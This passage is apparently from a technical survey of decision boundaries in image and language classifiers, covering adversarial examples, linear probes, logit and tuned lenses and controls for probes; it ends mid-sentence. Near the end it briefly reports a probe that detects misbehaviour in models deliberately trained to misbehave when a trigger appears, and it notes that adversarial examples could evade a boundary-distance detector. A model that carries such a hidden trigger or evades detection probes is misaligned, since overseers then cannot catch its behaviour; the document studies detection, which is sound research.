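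Labels are most convincing when they predict how the classifier responds to changes in the image. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear head on CLIP embeddings to separate melanoma from other skin lesions, and found that directions labelled as red or pink hues were among the strongest evidence against melanoma. When they added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1 to 82.8 per cent. Retraining the head with random variation along the red direction reduced the drop in melanoma accuracy from 20.6 to 5.1 percentage points.

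## Relating feature-space boundaries to images and text

The point on the cat-dog boundary nearest to the toy photograph's features is (2, 2, 4). Seeing what a borderline cat looks like requires an image with these features, but there may be no such image, exactly one, or a great many.

A boundary point in feature space corresponds to no image if the extractor can't produce that vector. Suppose the toy extractor ends with a rectifier, so no image can have a negative feature. The photograph's boundary point with truck, (0.6, −0.8, 4), then corresponds to no image. For this reason, Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, requires all features to be at least zero when searching for the nearest boundary point. With this condition, the nearest tie between cat and truck is (0, 0, 4), at a distance of 3.16 instead of 3. Even a vector without negative entries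 may not correspond to any image.

Many images can share a feature vector when an image contains more numbers than the vector. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which Yousefzadeh's network reduces to 64 features. Matching a given feature vector therefore imposes 64 conditions on 3,072 unknowns. If one image satisfies them, there is usually a family of solutions with about 3,008 dimensions, and the images in it need not look like photographs.

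### Inverting the network

An invertible network keeps all the information in its input, so each feature vector it produces comes from exactly one input. Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks*, build such a network from blocks that split their input into two halves, x_1 and x_2, and compute

y_1 = x_2 + F(x_1) and y_2 = x_1

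The function F need not be invertible, because y_2 equals x_1, and x_2 is y_1 − F(x_1). If F squares its input, for example, the block turns (3, 1) into (10, 3), and 10 − 3² = 1 recovers the second half. Ordinary networks also shrink images by pooling, which discards detail. Zhuang and colleagues replace pooling with a wavelet transform, which rearranges an image into four smaller ones without losing anything. A 110-layer network of this kind reconstructed CIFAR-10 images from its last block with an error of about 10⁻⁶.

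To explain a decision, Zhuang and colleagues project the feature vector onto the boundary between the two most probable classes, then run the network backwards from that point to produce a new input. The explanation is the difference between the new input and the original. In a classifier of handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy, an 8 lost its left half when moved to its boundary with 3, and a 7 gained a line at the bottom when moved to its boundary with 2. A person might make the same changes, but they show only a few digits and do not measure how often the results are this readable.

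They also rank the inputs by multiplying each input's change by the slope of the output at the boundary point. On artificial data where only three of the ten inputs mattered, this ranking identified those three. In their autism study, Zhuang and colleagues used a similar ranking on brain scans of 1,035 people, each described by 19,900 connections between brain regions. The top tenth of the connections predicted six scores of autism severity better than all the connections together, although the correlation with the total score rose only from 0.14 to 0.18. They averaged the importance over the entire dataset, so the people used to test the predictions seem to have also influenced which connections were selected.

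Because the invertible network loses no information, its feature vector is as long as the input. With 3,072 features and ten classes, at least 3,063 dimensions have no effect on the classification. The last layer also averages each channel (a grid with one value per image position) before computing the logits, so the boundary normal has the same entry at every position in a channel. Moving along the normal therefore shifts each channel evenly, and a local change, such as half of an 8 fading, arises only when the network is run backwards to produce an image. That image, like the boundary point, also depends on the coordinates of the feature space.

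### Moving generated images across a boundary

An image generator can turn an ordinary network's feature vectors into pictures. Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, do this for the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. They use StyleGAN-XL, which turns a list of numbers called a style code into a realistic image of any ImageNet class. They generate 5,000 images for each of several classes, record each image's style code and feature vector, and fit a linear regression that predicts the codes from the features. StyleGAN-XL can then make a picture from the code predicted for any feature vector, even if no photograph has those features.

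Gradient descent on an image's feature vector moves the image into another class. The objective rewards a higher logit for the target class and penalises the original class's logit with a weight of 0.6. Another term keeps the style code similar so that the picture still shows the same animal. The search stops when the classifier assigns the generated image to the target class.

This path is generally not the shortest route to the boundary. Without the similarity term, the toy photograph would move along w_dog − 0.6 w_cat = (−0.2, 1.4, 0) and reach the cat–dog boundary at (2.75, 2.75, 4) instead of at the nearest point, (2, 2, 4). Adding the same vector to every class's weight vector changes no prediction, but it would change the path because the objective weights the two logits differently. Weighting them equally would remove this problem.

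Wehrheim and colleagues then measure what changes in the pictures. They train a model on five hand-labelled images per class to outline nine parts, such as ears, legs and eyes, and record the area, brightness, smoothness, elongation and angle of each. Between pug and Chihuahua, the ears grew continuously along the path, while brightness levelled off after the boundary. Between Border Collie and Chihuahua, the head, eyes and body became brighter around the boundary. The images just before and just after the boundary looked the same, although the class probability jumped between them, so a single borderline image would have explained little.

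These measurements suggest which properties matter but don't prove that the classifier uses them. The regression learns which style codes go with which features in the generated images. If Chihuahuas in those images tend to have both large ears and bright fur, changing a feature that responds only to ears may also brighten the fur. One could test the role of the ears by editing only the ears and running the classifier again. The regression also uses all 2,048 features, including directions that affect no margin. So far, the method works only with generated images and doesn't extend to vision transformers.

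### Attributing the margin to pixels

One can also leave the image unchanged and calculate how strongly the margin responds to each pixel. This is the gradient of the margin, ∇z_i − ∇z_j, which can be displayed as a map over the image.

Wang and Wang proposed a version in 2022 that compares a class t with all the others at once:

∇z_t − (sum over other classes s of α_s ∇z_s), where α_s = p_s / (1 − p_t)

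Multiplying this by p_t(1 − p_t) gives the gradient of the probability p_t, so differentiating the probability instead of the logit gives the same map up to scale. For the toy photograph, nearly all the probability not assigned to cat is assigned to dog, so the map is almost identical to the gradient of the cat–dog margin.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments. They first changed each pixel by at most 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction indicated by a map. In nine ImageNet networks, changes based on the margin or on the weighted comparison raised the class's probability and the accuracy, while changes based on the logit alone mainly raised the logit. They note that this is expected, because the weighted map follows the gradient of the probability.

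Eriksson and colleagues ran a second experiment with a classifier of 200 bird species, using images for which the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. They made the maps with Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer. They then kept the regions that favoured one class, blurred the rest, and measured that class's share of the top two classes' combined probability.

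| Regions kept | Share in the whole image | Share with logit map | Share with weighted map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those favouring the top class | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Those favouring the second class | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

The weighted map was much better at finding the regions that support the second class against the first. However, the heatmaps differed from those in the original article, with much larger negative areas. The original article gave few details of how to draw the maps, contained an error in one equation and misreported the size of the pixel changes. When one class dominated, the weighted map added little, and keeping the favourable regions left the top class with a probability of about 0.98 whichever map was used. In such cases the remaining probability is often spread over many classes whose gradients partly cancel. The gradient of a single margin does not average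 over classes, so it explains one particular boundary better.

Many networks, including ResNet-50, obtain h by averaging a grid of feature vectors over the image positions. Apart from the biases, the margin is then an exact sum of contributions from the positions. A position with feature vector a contributes (w_i − w_j) · a, divided by the number of positions. If the left half of the toy photograph has the features (5, 1, 4) and the right half has (1, 1, 4), the left half contributes the whole cat–dog margin of 2 and the right half contributes nothing. The margin does not divide exactly among pixels, because each position's features also depend on the surrounding image. Transformers mix information from distant positions even more freely. In tests by Eriksson and colleagues, Grad-CAM maps for a vision transformer were mostly meaningless, and maps that traced the flow of attention through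 the layers worked better.

### Text on either side of a boundary

One can't move a text gradually across a boundary, because there is no word halfway between "good" and "bad". There are finitely many texts of a given length, so it would be a coincidence if the feature vector of one of them lay exactly on the boundary. But one can find two similar texts on opposite sides, such as Wong and colleagues' toxic comment with and without the word "christianity".

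Gradients can help to find such pairs. A language model first converts each token into a vector e. Replacing token a with token b changes the margin by roughly

g · (e_b − e_a)

where g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the vector at that position. Replacing a word is a large step, so this estimate is useful only for choosing candidates. One then has to run the model on each changed text, and check that the new text still makes sense.

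### Close in pixels, far in features

Yousefzadeh computed the nearest boundary points for a CIFAR-10 network with over 90 per cent accuracy. For one photograph of a cat, the nearest boundary was with bird, at a distance of 2.55, followed by dog at 2.63, and the furthest was with truck at 3.85. The features of 506 other images from the dataset were within 2.55 of the photograph's features, so the network must also classify all of those images as cats. In feature space, the boundary was therefore far from the photograph compared with the distances between images.

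Yousefzadeh next searched for the image closest to the photograph, in pixels, whose features match the bird boundary point. The result looked very different from the photograph. Tiny changes to the pixels are still often enough to change a network's decision, because they can take the features to a different part of the boundary, further away in feature space.

An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. It looks unchanged to a person, but its feature vector is on the other side of a boundary. Another test image was 2.494 from its nearest boundary, and after it was altered so that the network classified it as an airplane, it was 0.0001 from a boundary. All feature vectors within 2.494 of the original belong to the original class, so a barely visible change must have moved the features at least that far. The extractor turns a small change in the image into a large change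 in the features, while the head's boundaries stay in the same place.

Yousefzadeh suggests detecting adversarial examples by their unusual closeness to a boundary, and a simple threshold separated all of them from the genuine test images. However, the attack methods named in the study include DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, so its images end up next to a boundary. An attacker who moved images farther past the boundary could avoid detection, and Yousefzadeh leaves such attacks to future work.

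An image can also be close to a boundary because something visible in it makes it ambiguous for the network. One test photograph, of a bird between parallel wires, was 0.37 from a boundary. When Yousefzadeh edited out the wires, the distance rose to 1.23.

### Converting one distance into the other

Let m(x) be the margin as a function of the pixels x, and g its gradient. For a small change δ,

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g · δ

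Setting the right-hand side to zero gives a flat boundary with normal g, so the distance formula for flat boundaries gives the first-order estimate

input distance ≈ |m| / |g|

By the chain rule, g = Jᵀn, where n is the boundary normal in feature space and the matrix J contains the slope of every feature with respect to every pixel. Dividing |m|/|n|, the distance in feature space, by the input distance gives

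feature distance / input distance ≈ |Jᵀn| / |n|

The right-hand side is the factor by which the extractor amplifies small changes along the normal. If this factor is 20, the photograph's distance of 1.41 from the cat–dog boundary in feature space corresponds to about 0.07 in pixel space.

The estimate is exact if the margin changes at a constant rate all the way to the boundary. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, derive a case where this holds. Two equally common classes have inputs that follow Gaussian distributions with the same variance in every direction. Let r be an input's distance from the boundary and α the distance between the class averages divided by the variance. The ideal output under the cross-entropy loss is then αr, so the estimate is correct everywhere.

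Under a squared-error loss with targets of 1 and −1, the ideal output at distance r from the boundary is tanh(αr/2), which flattens out as r grows. Dividing this output by its slope gives an estimated distance of sinh(αr)/α. With α = 1, the estimate is 3.6 at a true distance of 2 and 74 at a true distance of 5. The estimate is badly wrong for one of the two outputs even though both have the same boundary.

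Other networks can also produce underestimates if the margin becomes less sensitive to changes in the image on the way to the boundary. The estimate also fails when the gradient is close to zero, when rectifiers switch on or off along the route, or when the required pixel values are outside the permitted range. If a third class scores higher than the two being compared, those two are tied at the boundary, but not for the highest score. DeepFool therefore recalculates the gradient after every step. Anyone who reports an estimated distance should at least run the network on the changed image to check whether the decision changes.

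### Where the network is most sensitive

Panahi and colleagues show that, even in ideal classifiers, looking for boundaries where the network is most sensitive to small changes in its input works for some outputs but not for others.

| Output | Sensitivity at the boundary |
| --- | --- |
| Probability, two classes | Highest |
| Logit trained with cross-entropy, two classes | The same as everywhere else |
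| Output trained with squared error, two classes | Highest |
| Probabilities, three classes | A local maximum or minimum, depending on the place |
| Hidden features | Can be higher elsewhere |

With two classes, the slope of the probability is p(1 − p) times the slope of the margin. This factor is largest at the boundary, where p = 0.5, so the probability can be most sensitive there even if the margin is equally sensitive everywhere.

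For three classes with evenly spaced averages, whether sensitivity rises or falls away from the boundary depends on a, the probability of each of the two tied classes. Sensitivity rises on both sides if a is below about 0.379, as it is near the point where all three classes meet, and falls if a is above that value. In both cases, the input direction with the strongest effect is perpendicular to the boundary. In a small network trained on such data, sensitivity at the boundary had the predicted minimum when a was 0.35 and the predicted maximum when a was 0.40.

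Hidden features can also change sharply in directions the head does not use. Panahi and colleagues give an example with two hidden features, tanh(x) and tanh(2(x − 1)), and a head that uses only the first. The sensitivity of the features is 1.01 at the boundary, x = 0, and rises to 2.04 at x = 1, although the part that affects the decision falls from 1 to 0.42. In a small network trained on two interleaved half-moons, 19 per cent of the test points had a higher hidden sensitivity than their nearest boundary points. Fine-tuning that penalised the unused directions and concentrated the useful sensitivity at the boundary reduced that share to 0.1 per cent.

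The theorems describe ideal classifiers for simple data, so they do not predict what a photograph classifier will do. But they show that high sensitivity does not always mark a boundary. Tracking the margin until it reaches zero is a safer way to locate one.

### How boundaries surround an image

The distance to the nearest boundary describes only one of the thousands of directions in which an image can change. Paiton and colleagues searched around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, all classified correctly, for boundaries in up to 50 directions. The first direction leads to the nearest boundary they could find, and each later one leads to the nearest they could find at right angles to all the earlier directions. The search can miss closer points, so the distances are upper limits.

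They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained networks, which also learn from adversarial examples. The percentages below are accuracies after a step of length 0.25. Such a step, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 numbers, changes each number by about one of the usual 256 brightness levels.

| Change to the image | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 91% |
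| Step along the 1st direction | 2% | 80% |
| Step along the 10th direction | 10% | 91% |

For most images, the ordinary network has a boundary very close by in at least ten independent directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly as Paiton and colleagues added directions, and boundaries were usually also close in the directions between them. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or lie on thin spikes of another class's region.

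Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at boundary points around 50 of the images. They used networks with smooth activation functions, because the boundaries of a ReLU network are flat except where their pieces meet. In ordinary networks, boundaries near the images curved away from them on average. After adversarial training, the boundaries were further away and flatter, especially close to the images. (The measured distances grew, although one sentence in the abstract could suggest that they shrink.) Training affected distance and curvature more than the choice between the two architectures they compared.

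Around most kinds of image, adversarial training also made the neighbouring classes more varied, and Paiton and colleagues found that these classes were less closely related in meaning to the image's own class. The class easiest to reach by changing pixels is therefore a poor guide to the class an image most resembles.

The directions in which the boundary is close are related to what the network learned. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues trained a network on artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which separated the classes. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along that direction, but 12.4 when they searched all perpendicular directions.

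For ImageNet networks, small changes to an image's coarse patterns were enough to reach the decision boundary, while changes to fine detail had to be large. Swapping coarse and fine patterns in the training images largely reversed this, so the distances depended on the data and not only on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, where networks also use fine detail, an ordinary network's accuracy fell to 27 per cent on images without it. A network trained only on such smoothed images lost only 3 percentage points on the originals, and changes to fine detail had to be large to reach its boundaries. Some adversarial changes may therefore use patterns that predict the class in the training data, even if people hardly notice them.

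### Two-dimensional pictures of boundaries

People often draw a classifier's regions as a coloured map. A common method places the dataset's images on a plane with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar items together. A second network then learns to turn each position on the plane back into an image, and the colour at that position shows how the classifier labels the generated image. The widths of regions and lengths of borders on the map are unreliable because it shows only a single curved surface through input space and t-SNE distorts distances.

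In *ShapDBM*, Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026) checked such maps by counting the dataset images that lie in a region with the colour of their predicted class. For a house-number classifier with 95.3 per cent accuracy, the ordinary map placed only 25.3 per cent of the images correctly. The map was broken into many small islands, and a reader could easily blame the classifier for this.

Arranging the images by their Shapley values, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the classifier's output, raised the share of correctly placed images on this map to 85.4 per cent. The new map had separate regions for light and dark versions of the digits 3 and 7, a difference visible in the images. But the same change lowered the share from 96.8 to 91.8 per cent on handwritten digits and from 49.4 to 44.4 per cent on four classes of CIFAR-10.

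One should therefore calculate this share before drawing conclusions from a map. It also helps to convert some of the dataset's images to positions on the map and back. Watkin and colleagues found that the reconstructed CIFAR-10 images did not resemble the originals, so a map built from them is weak evidence of how the classifier behaves on real photographs. Separate islands on a map may also be parts of a single region, connected outside the surface that the map shows.

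A flat cross-section avoids these distortions. Paiton and colleagues choose two directions at right angles, add different amounts of both to a real image, and colour each result by its predicted class. Every point is an actual input as long as its pixel values stay within range, and distances on the page are true distances. The picture shows only one of many possible planes, so its caption should state how the plane was chosen.

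The same approach works in feature space, where the boundaries are flat. A plane through h that contains the normals of two boundaries also contains both boundary points, so it shows both distances correctly. For the photograph and its boundaries with dog and truck, this is the plane of the first two features, with the third fixed at 4.

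## Comparing the model's own readout with trained probes

The head's flat boundaries exist only in the last feature space. An earlier layer also has a surface where the network scores cat and dog equally, but the layers in between bend it, and it has no simple formula. Researchers therefore substitute a flat boundary, either by training a probe on that layer's features or by applying the network's own head to them. The two methods can disagree on the same input, because a probe's boundary shows what a linear classifier can extract from the features, while the head's boundary determines the output.

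### Training a probe at each layer

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced layer-by-layer probing. One runs labelled inputs through the trained network, records the feature vector h_ℓ at each layer ℓ, and fits a separate linear classifier to each layer's features:

p = softmax(W_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

A linear probe is a classifier trained on one layer's features while the network stays unchanged. Its error on held-out inputs measures how well a linear classifier can separate the classes at that layer. Fitting the probe is a convex problem, so a high error doesn't come from a poor local minimum. Early layers can have millions of features, enough for a probe to fit even random labels, so Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the image or used a random subset of the features.

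In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the probe error was 99 per cent at the input, 94 per cent after the first of 16 blocks, 51 per cent after the thirteenth and 31 per cent after the last. It fell at every block except the eighth, where it rose by one point. A later layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer it is computed from, so the early layers must already contain the information that the later probes rely on, but in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

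Some of the improvement in probe accuracy does not come from training. In a small network for handwritten digits, randomly initialised layers reduced the probe error from 8 to 2 per cent. One should therefore compare a probe on a trained network with a probe on an untrained copy.

Later work suggests that separability rises mainly for properties the output requires. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a small network that solves puzzles by updating two internal states over 16 steps. They probed the state from which the network computes its answer on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about transforming coloured grids. From the first step to the last, probe accuracy for a cell's colour in the correct output rose from 81 to 89 per cent, but accuracy for its colour in the input fell from 92 to 81 per cent.

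### Applying the head to earlier layers

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, requires no training. It multiplies the features of an earlier layer by the head's weight matrix W, usually after the model's final normalisation step:

z_ℓ = W h_ℓ

Applying the model's own classification head to an intermediate layer gives the output the network would produce if it skipped the remaining layers. This works in transformers because every block adds to a feature vector of constant length, so the head fits at any layer. In ResNet-50, the head takes 2,048 features, and only the last three blocks output that many channels.

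However, an earlier layer may store the same information in different coordinates. Suppose an earlier layer of the toy network stores the first two features in swapped order, so the cat photograph has the vector (1, 3, 4) instead of (3, 1, 4). The logit lens then gives a logit of 5 for cat and 7 for dog, although the network finally classifies the photograph as cat.

The tuned lens corrects this by learning a matrix A_ℓ and a shift c_ℓ for each layer:

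z_ℓ = W(A_ℓ h_ℓ + c_ℓ)

In the toy case, A_ℓ only has to swap the two features back, which restores the logits of 7 and 5. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final probabilities and the lens's. Training doesn't use the true labels, so a good tuned lens also reproduces the model's mistakes. At layer ℓ, the lens's boundary between classes i and j is flat, with normal A_ℓᵀ(w_i − w_j).

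| Method | What one fits | Fitted to | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | A new classifier per layer | True labels | Can a linear classifier extract the label here? |
| Logit lens | Nothing | – | What would the head output for these features? |
| Tuned lens | A matrix and a shift per layer | The model's final probabilities | How well do these features predict the final output? |

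Because the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, it can hide intermediate steps. For example, if a model computes that Paris is in France before it computes the currency, the tuned lens may show "euro" at a layer where the model has only computed "France".

The more recent Jacobian lens replaces A_ℓ with the average derivative of the final features with respect to h_ℓ, taken over many prompts and later positions. It estimates which words the current features would make more likely, both next and later in the text. Barez and colleagues report that it is most informative in the middle layers, roughly 38 to 92 per cent of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. All these lenses show what one can decode from the features, but they don't prove that the model uses that information.

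### When a probe and the output disagree

Each class in the toy training set has one photograph whose third feature is 4 and one whose third feature is 0. Suppose the photographs with a 4 were taken outdoors and the others indoors. A probe with weights (0, 0, 1) and a threshold of 2 then separates the two groups perfectly, but no margin depends on the third feature, so this information has no effect on the classification.

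A probe can also disagree with the model's output about the question the model is answering. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested this with 80 yes/no questions about cause and effect from CLADDER. The text of each question contradicts common sense, for example by describing a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and the correct answer follows from the text.

They trained a logistic regression probe on the last-token features of other questions, whose text agrees with common sense, and used those same questions to choose the layer. They then applied the probe unchanged to the 80 test questions. For the model's own answer, they compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which amounts to checking which side of the boundary with normal w_yes − w_no the final features lie on.

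| Readout, across eight models | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Probe at the chosen layer | at least 96.9% |
| Logit lens on intermediate features | 50.0–58.3% |
| The model's yes/no output | 35.0–52.5% |

The gap did not close as models grew from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Imbalanced answers don't explain it, since "Yes" was correct for 47.5 per cent of the questions. A misplaced threshold doesn't seem to be the cause either, because refitting the scale and offset of the yes/no scores left most of the errors.

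Qwen2.5-7B scored 26 per cent when asked whether one thing caused the other, but 99 per cent when asked to choose between two options, A and B, that showed the causal arrow in opposite directions. So the model can use the relevant information in its output, at least when the prompt offers these two options.

It is less clear that the probe detects causal direction itself. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label in the main experiment is partly confounded with the format of the question, so they wrote a stricter set of questions that separates direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. On these questions, the probe on Qwen2.5-14B and the model's yes/no output were both right every time. These figures show no gap between the two, although Ding and Zhang write that the gap survives this test. The main result is good evidence that a model can have the information and still answer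 wrongly, but weaker evidence about what the probe has learned.

### Equally accurate probes with different normals

Even when a probe is accurate, its normal depends on how one fits it. Three methods are common:

- The difference of class averages, μ_cat − μ_dog.
- The covariance-corrected direction, Σ_W⁻¹(μ_cat − μ_dog), where Σ_W is the covariance matrix of the features within the classes.
- Logistic regression, which chooses the weights that minimise the cross-entropy loss, usually with a penalty on large weights.

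Suppose an earlier layer has two features. Three cat photographs have the vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 1), and three dog photographs have the negatives of those vectors. The cat average is (2, 1) and the dog average is (−2, −1), so the difference of averages points along (2, 1). All three methods give a boundary that passes through the origin.

Within each class, the first feature has four times the variance of the second, and the two tend to move in opposite directions:

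Σ_W = ⅔ × [4, −1; −1, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying the inverse of this matrix by (2, 1) gives a vector along (1, 2). The correction puts more weight on the second feature because it is less noisy.

Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the boundary with the widest possible gap between the classes, as in the section on training. Here the points nearest that boundary are (2, 0), (0, 2) and their mirror images, so its normal points along (1, 1). A very strong penalty turns the normal towards (2, 1), and weaker penalties give directions in between.

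| Method | Normal | Scores of the three cats | Prediction for (3, −2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of averages | (2, 1) | 4, 2, 9 | cat |
| Covariance-corrected | (1, 2) | 2, 4, 6 | dog |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | (1, 1) | 2, 2, 5 | cat |

All three classify the six photographs perfectly, but the normals of the first two are 37 degrees apart, and those two classify a new input differently. A classifier's weights partly serve to cancel noise, as Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) note in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, so the weights don't in general point from one class average to the other.

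The disagreement can be much larger in language models. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested models on a benchmark of 41 conflicts between instructions, such as a developer asking for JSON while the user asks for plain prose. They used the features at the end of the prompt to predict which instruction Llama-3.1-8B would follow, with equal numbers of examples of each outcome.

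| Method | Best accuracy | Layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of averages | 81% | 14 |
| Covariance-corrected | 97% | 26 |
| Logistic regression | 92% | 20 |

The absolute cosine between the difference of averages and the corrected direction, averaged over layers, was 0.022. It was 0.069 between the difference of averages and the logistic regression direction, and 0.296 between the logistic regression direction and the corrected direction. Two random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012, so the lowest value is not far above chance. The layer that looks most informative also depends on the method.

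Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe the three directions as normals to the same separating hyperplane, but a hyperplane has only one normal direction. The probes have different boundaries that classify many of the same inputs correctly, and their accuracies also differ.

The low cosines also depend partly on the coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out that a difference of averages is a step between feature vectors, while a probe's weights are coefficients that multiply features. As in the section on coordinates, if one feature becomes ten times larger, its coefficient must become ten times smaller to keep the same predictions. The step grows tenfold in that feature, so the cosine between the step and the weights changes. In coordinates where Σ_W is the identity matrix, the difference of averages and the corrected direction are the same.

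### Controls for a probe

The simplest check is to refit the probe after shuffling the labels. If it still scores well on held-out inputs, something is wrong with the test. In the study of conflicting instructions, shuffling reduced accuracy to between 49.4 and 49.8 per cent. In Ding and Zhang's experiment, the real probe scored 30 to 36 percentage points higher than the shuffled version, which puts the shuffled version at roughly 61 to 70 per cent. A baseline of 50 per cent would therefore have been wrong for that experiment.

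Shuffling doesn't rule out the possibility that a probe relies on an easier cue that correlates with the label. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on basic properties of each prompt, such as the type of conflict and the style of the instructions. It reached 80 per cent without any of the model's features, so the model's internals are needed to explain only the remaining 17 points of the best probe's 97 per cent.

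A control task (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives the probe random labels that still follow some simple pattern in the inputs. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. In a careful example, Mehrafarin and Konstas let a language model reason step by step, then copied single feature vectors from that run into another run where the model had to answer at once. A probe predicted which vectors would lead to a correct answer with an average AUROC of 0.84 across 25 tasks on Llama-3.1-8B.

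Vectors from early in the reasoning are more often successful, so the probe might have detected only position. In one control, all vectors at the same position shared a random label, and the AUROC was 0.62. Another control shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate, and the AUROC was 0.55. Position therefore explains only a small part of the real probe's performance.

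Testing a probe on a different distribution shows whether it has learned the property or just the way one dataset expresses it. Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes averaged an AUROC of 0.71 on other tasks with the same type of reasoning and 0.65 on tasks with a different type. Ding and Zhang's probes averaged 67 per cent accuracy when tested on templates worded differently from the training ones. When Ding and Zhang left two families of questions out of training, the probes' accuracy on one of them fell to 8 per cent, although the model still answered those questions correctly. A probe's failure to transfer is therefore not necessarily evidence of a failure in the model.

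Some probes transfer surprisingly well. Barez and colleagues describe one that detects misbehaviour in models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. Its direction was the difference between the average features for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. Its AUROC was above 99 per cent, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the misbehaviour. The researchers who built it thought it worked because the two groups of features were so far apart that many directions separated them.

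That possibility is a good reason to test random directions too. This test projects the same features onto many random vectors, chooses a threshold for each on the training inputs, and compares their accuracy with the probe's. If many of them do nearly as well, the probe's normal is not special. Random vectors also provide a baseline for cosines, which averages 0.035 in absolute value for the 512 features in Rodrigues and Kang's network.

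Repeating the training with different seeds shows whether the normal is reproducible. Rodrigues and Kang trained the same probes on one network with five seeds, using different training and test mazes for each seed. The table gives the results for the state from which the network computes its answer.

| Property of a maze cell | Probe accuracy | Cosine across seeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wall | 100% | 0.79 |
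| On the shortest path | 98.6% | 0.77 |
| Corner | 81.0% | 0.19 |
| Near the goal | 84.9% | 0.06 |
| Dead end | 83.5% | 0.02 |

The dead-end probe reached 83.5 per cent in directions that had almost nothing in common, so no single direction should be interpreted. In Sudoku, probes for violations in rows, columns and boxes had cosines of about 0.95 with each other, but each probe had a cosine of only about 0.71 with its counterpart from another seed. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the three probes read a shared direction for broken rules. The lower agreement across seeds suggests that the training sample also shaped this direction.

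A probe's direction is likely to be unstable when the training set is small. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) fits probes with 2,049 parameters to 64 examples. It resamples the examples 200 times, refits the probe each time, and counts a direction as stable if its average cosine with the original exceeds 0.8. Stability doesn't show that the probe detects the right property, because a confound can be just as reproducible. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) makes this point about its own directions for chemical properties, most of which had a median cosine close to 1 under resampling.

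An ordinary cosine can also make two probes look more different than they are. If the features hardly vary in some direction, the probes' weights there can differ without affecting their scores. A covariance-weighted cosine takes this into account:

weighted cosine = w_1ᵀΣw_2 / √(w_1ᵀΣw_1 × w_2ᵀΣw_2)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of all the features, and the result is the correlation between the two probes' scores. In the six-photograph example, the difference of averages and the corrected direction have an ordinary cosine of 0.80 and a weighted cosine of 0.93. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) found a weighted cosine of 0.96 across five refits of a detector that uses CLIP features to identify AI-generated images. The detector's overall direction was reproducible, but the eight individual axes it combined were not.

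The weighted cosine also tracks transfer more closely than the ordinary cosine. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares probes for true and false statements across several domains, and finds that the weighted cosine accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well a probe did on a new domain, against 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) explains why. If the classes are balanced and their scores follow Gaussian distributions, the AUROC and the weighted cosine both depend on the probe's signal-to-noise ratio through similar S-shaped curves. But the comparison needs a reference probe trained on the new domain, so it can't replace a test on labelled data.

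The remaining check compares the probe with the head at the last layer, using the cosine between the probe's weights and the boundary normal w_i − w_j. Both vectors must be in the same coordinates, so if researchers standardised the features before training the probe, as they often do, they must first divide each probe weight by its feature's standard deviation. Even then, a few very large features can dominate the cosine. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports raw cosines between 0.63 and 0.99 for different splits of the same data, but does not interpret them.

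The weighted cosine avoids this problem because it is the correlation between the probe's score and the model's margin. It requires only the scores, so it also works for a probe on an earlier layer. It is best to compute it separately for each true class, because any two accurate readouts follow the label and therefore correlate across classes. In the example, the correlation falls from 0.93 to 0.69 among the cats alone.

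A high correlation at the last layer means that the probe and the head rank the inputs in nearly the same way. At an earlier layer, the correlation could be high even if the output does not depend on the probe's direction, so testing for that dependence requires an intervention.

### Why linear readouts work

It is puzzling that such simple probes succeed in networks with so many nonlinear steps. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture of transformers makes this necessary. Suppose some weighted sum of the logits, with weights φ, indicates whether a text is about France, whatever its wording. Since the logits are Wh, this sum is

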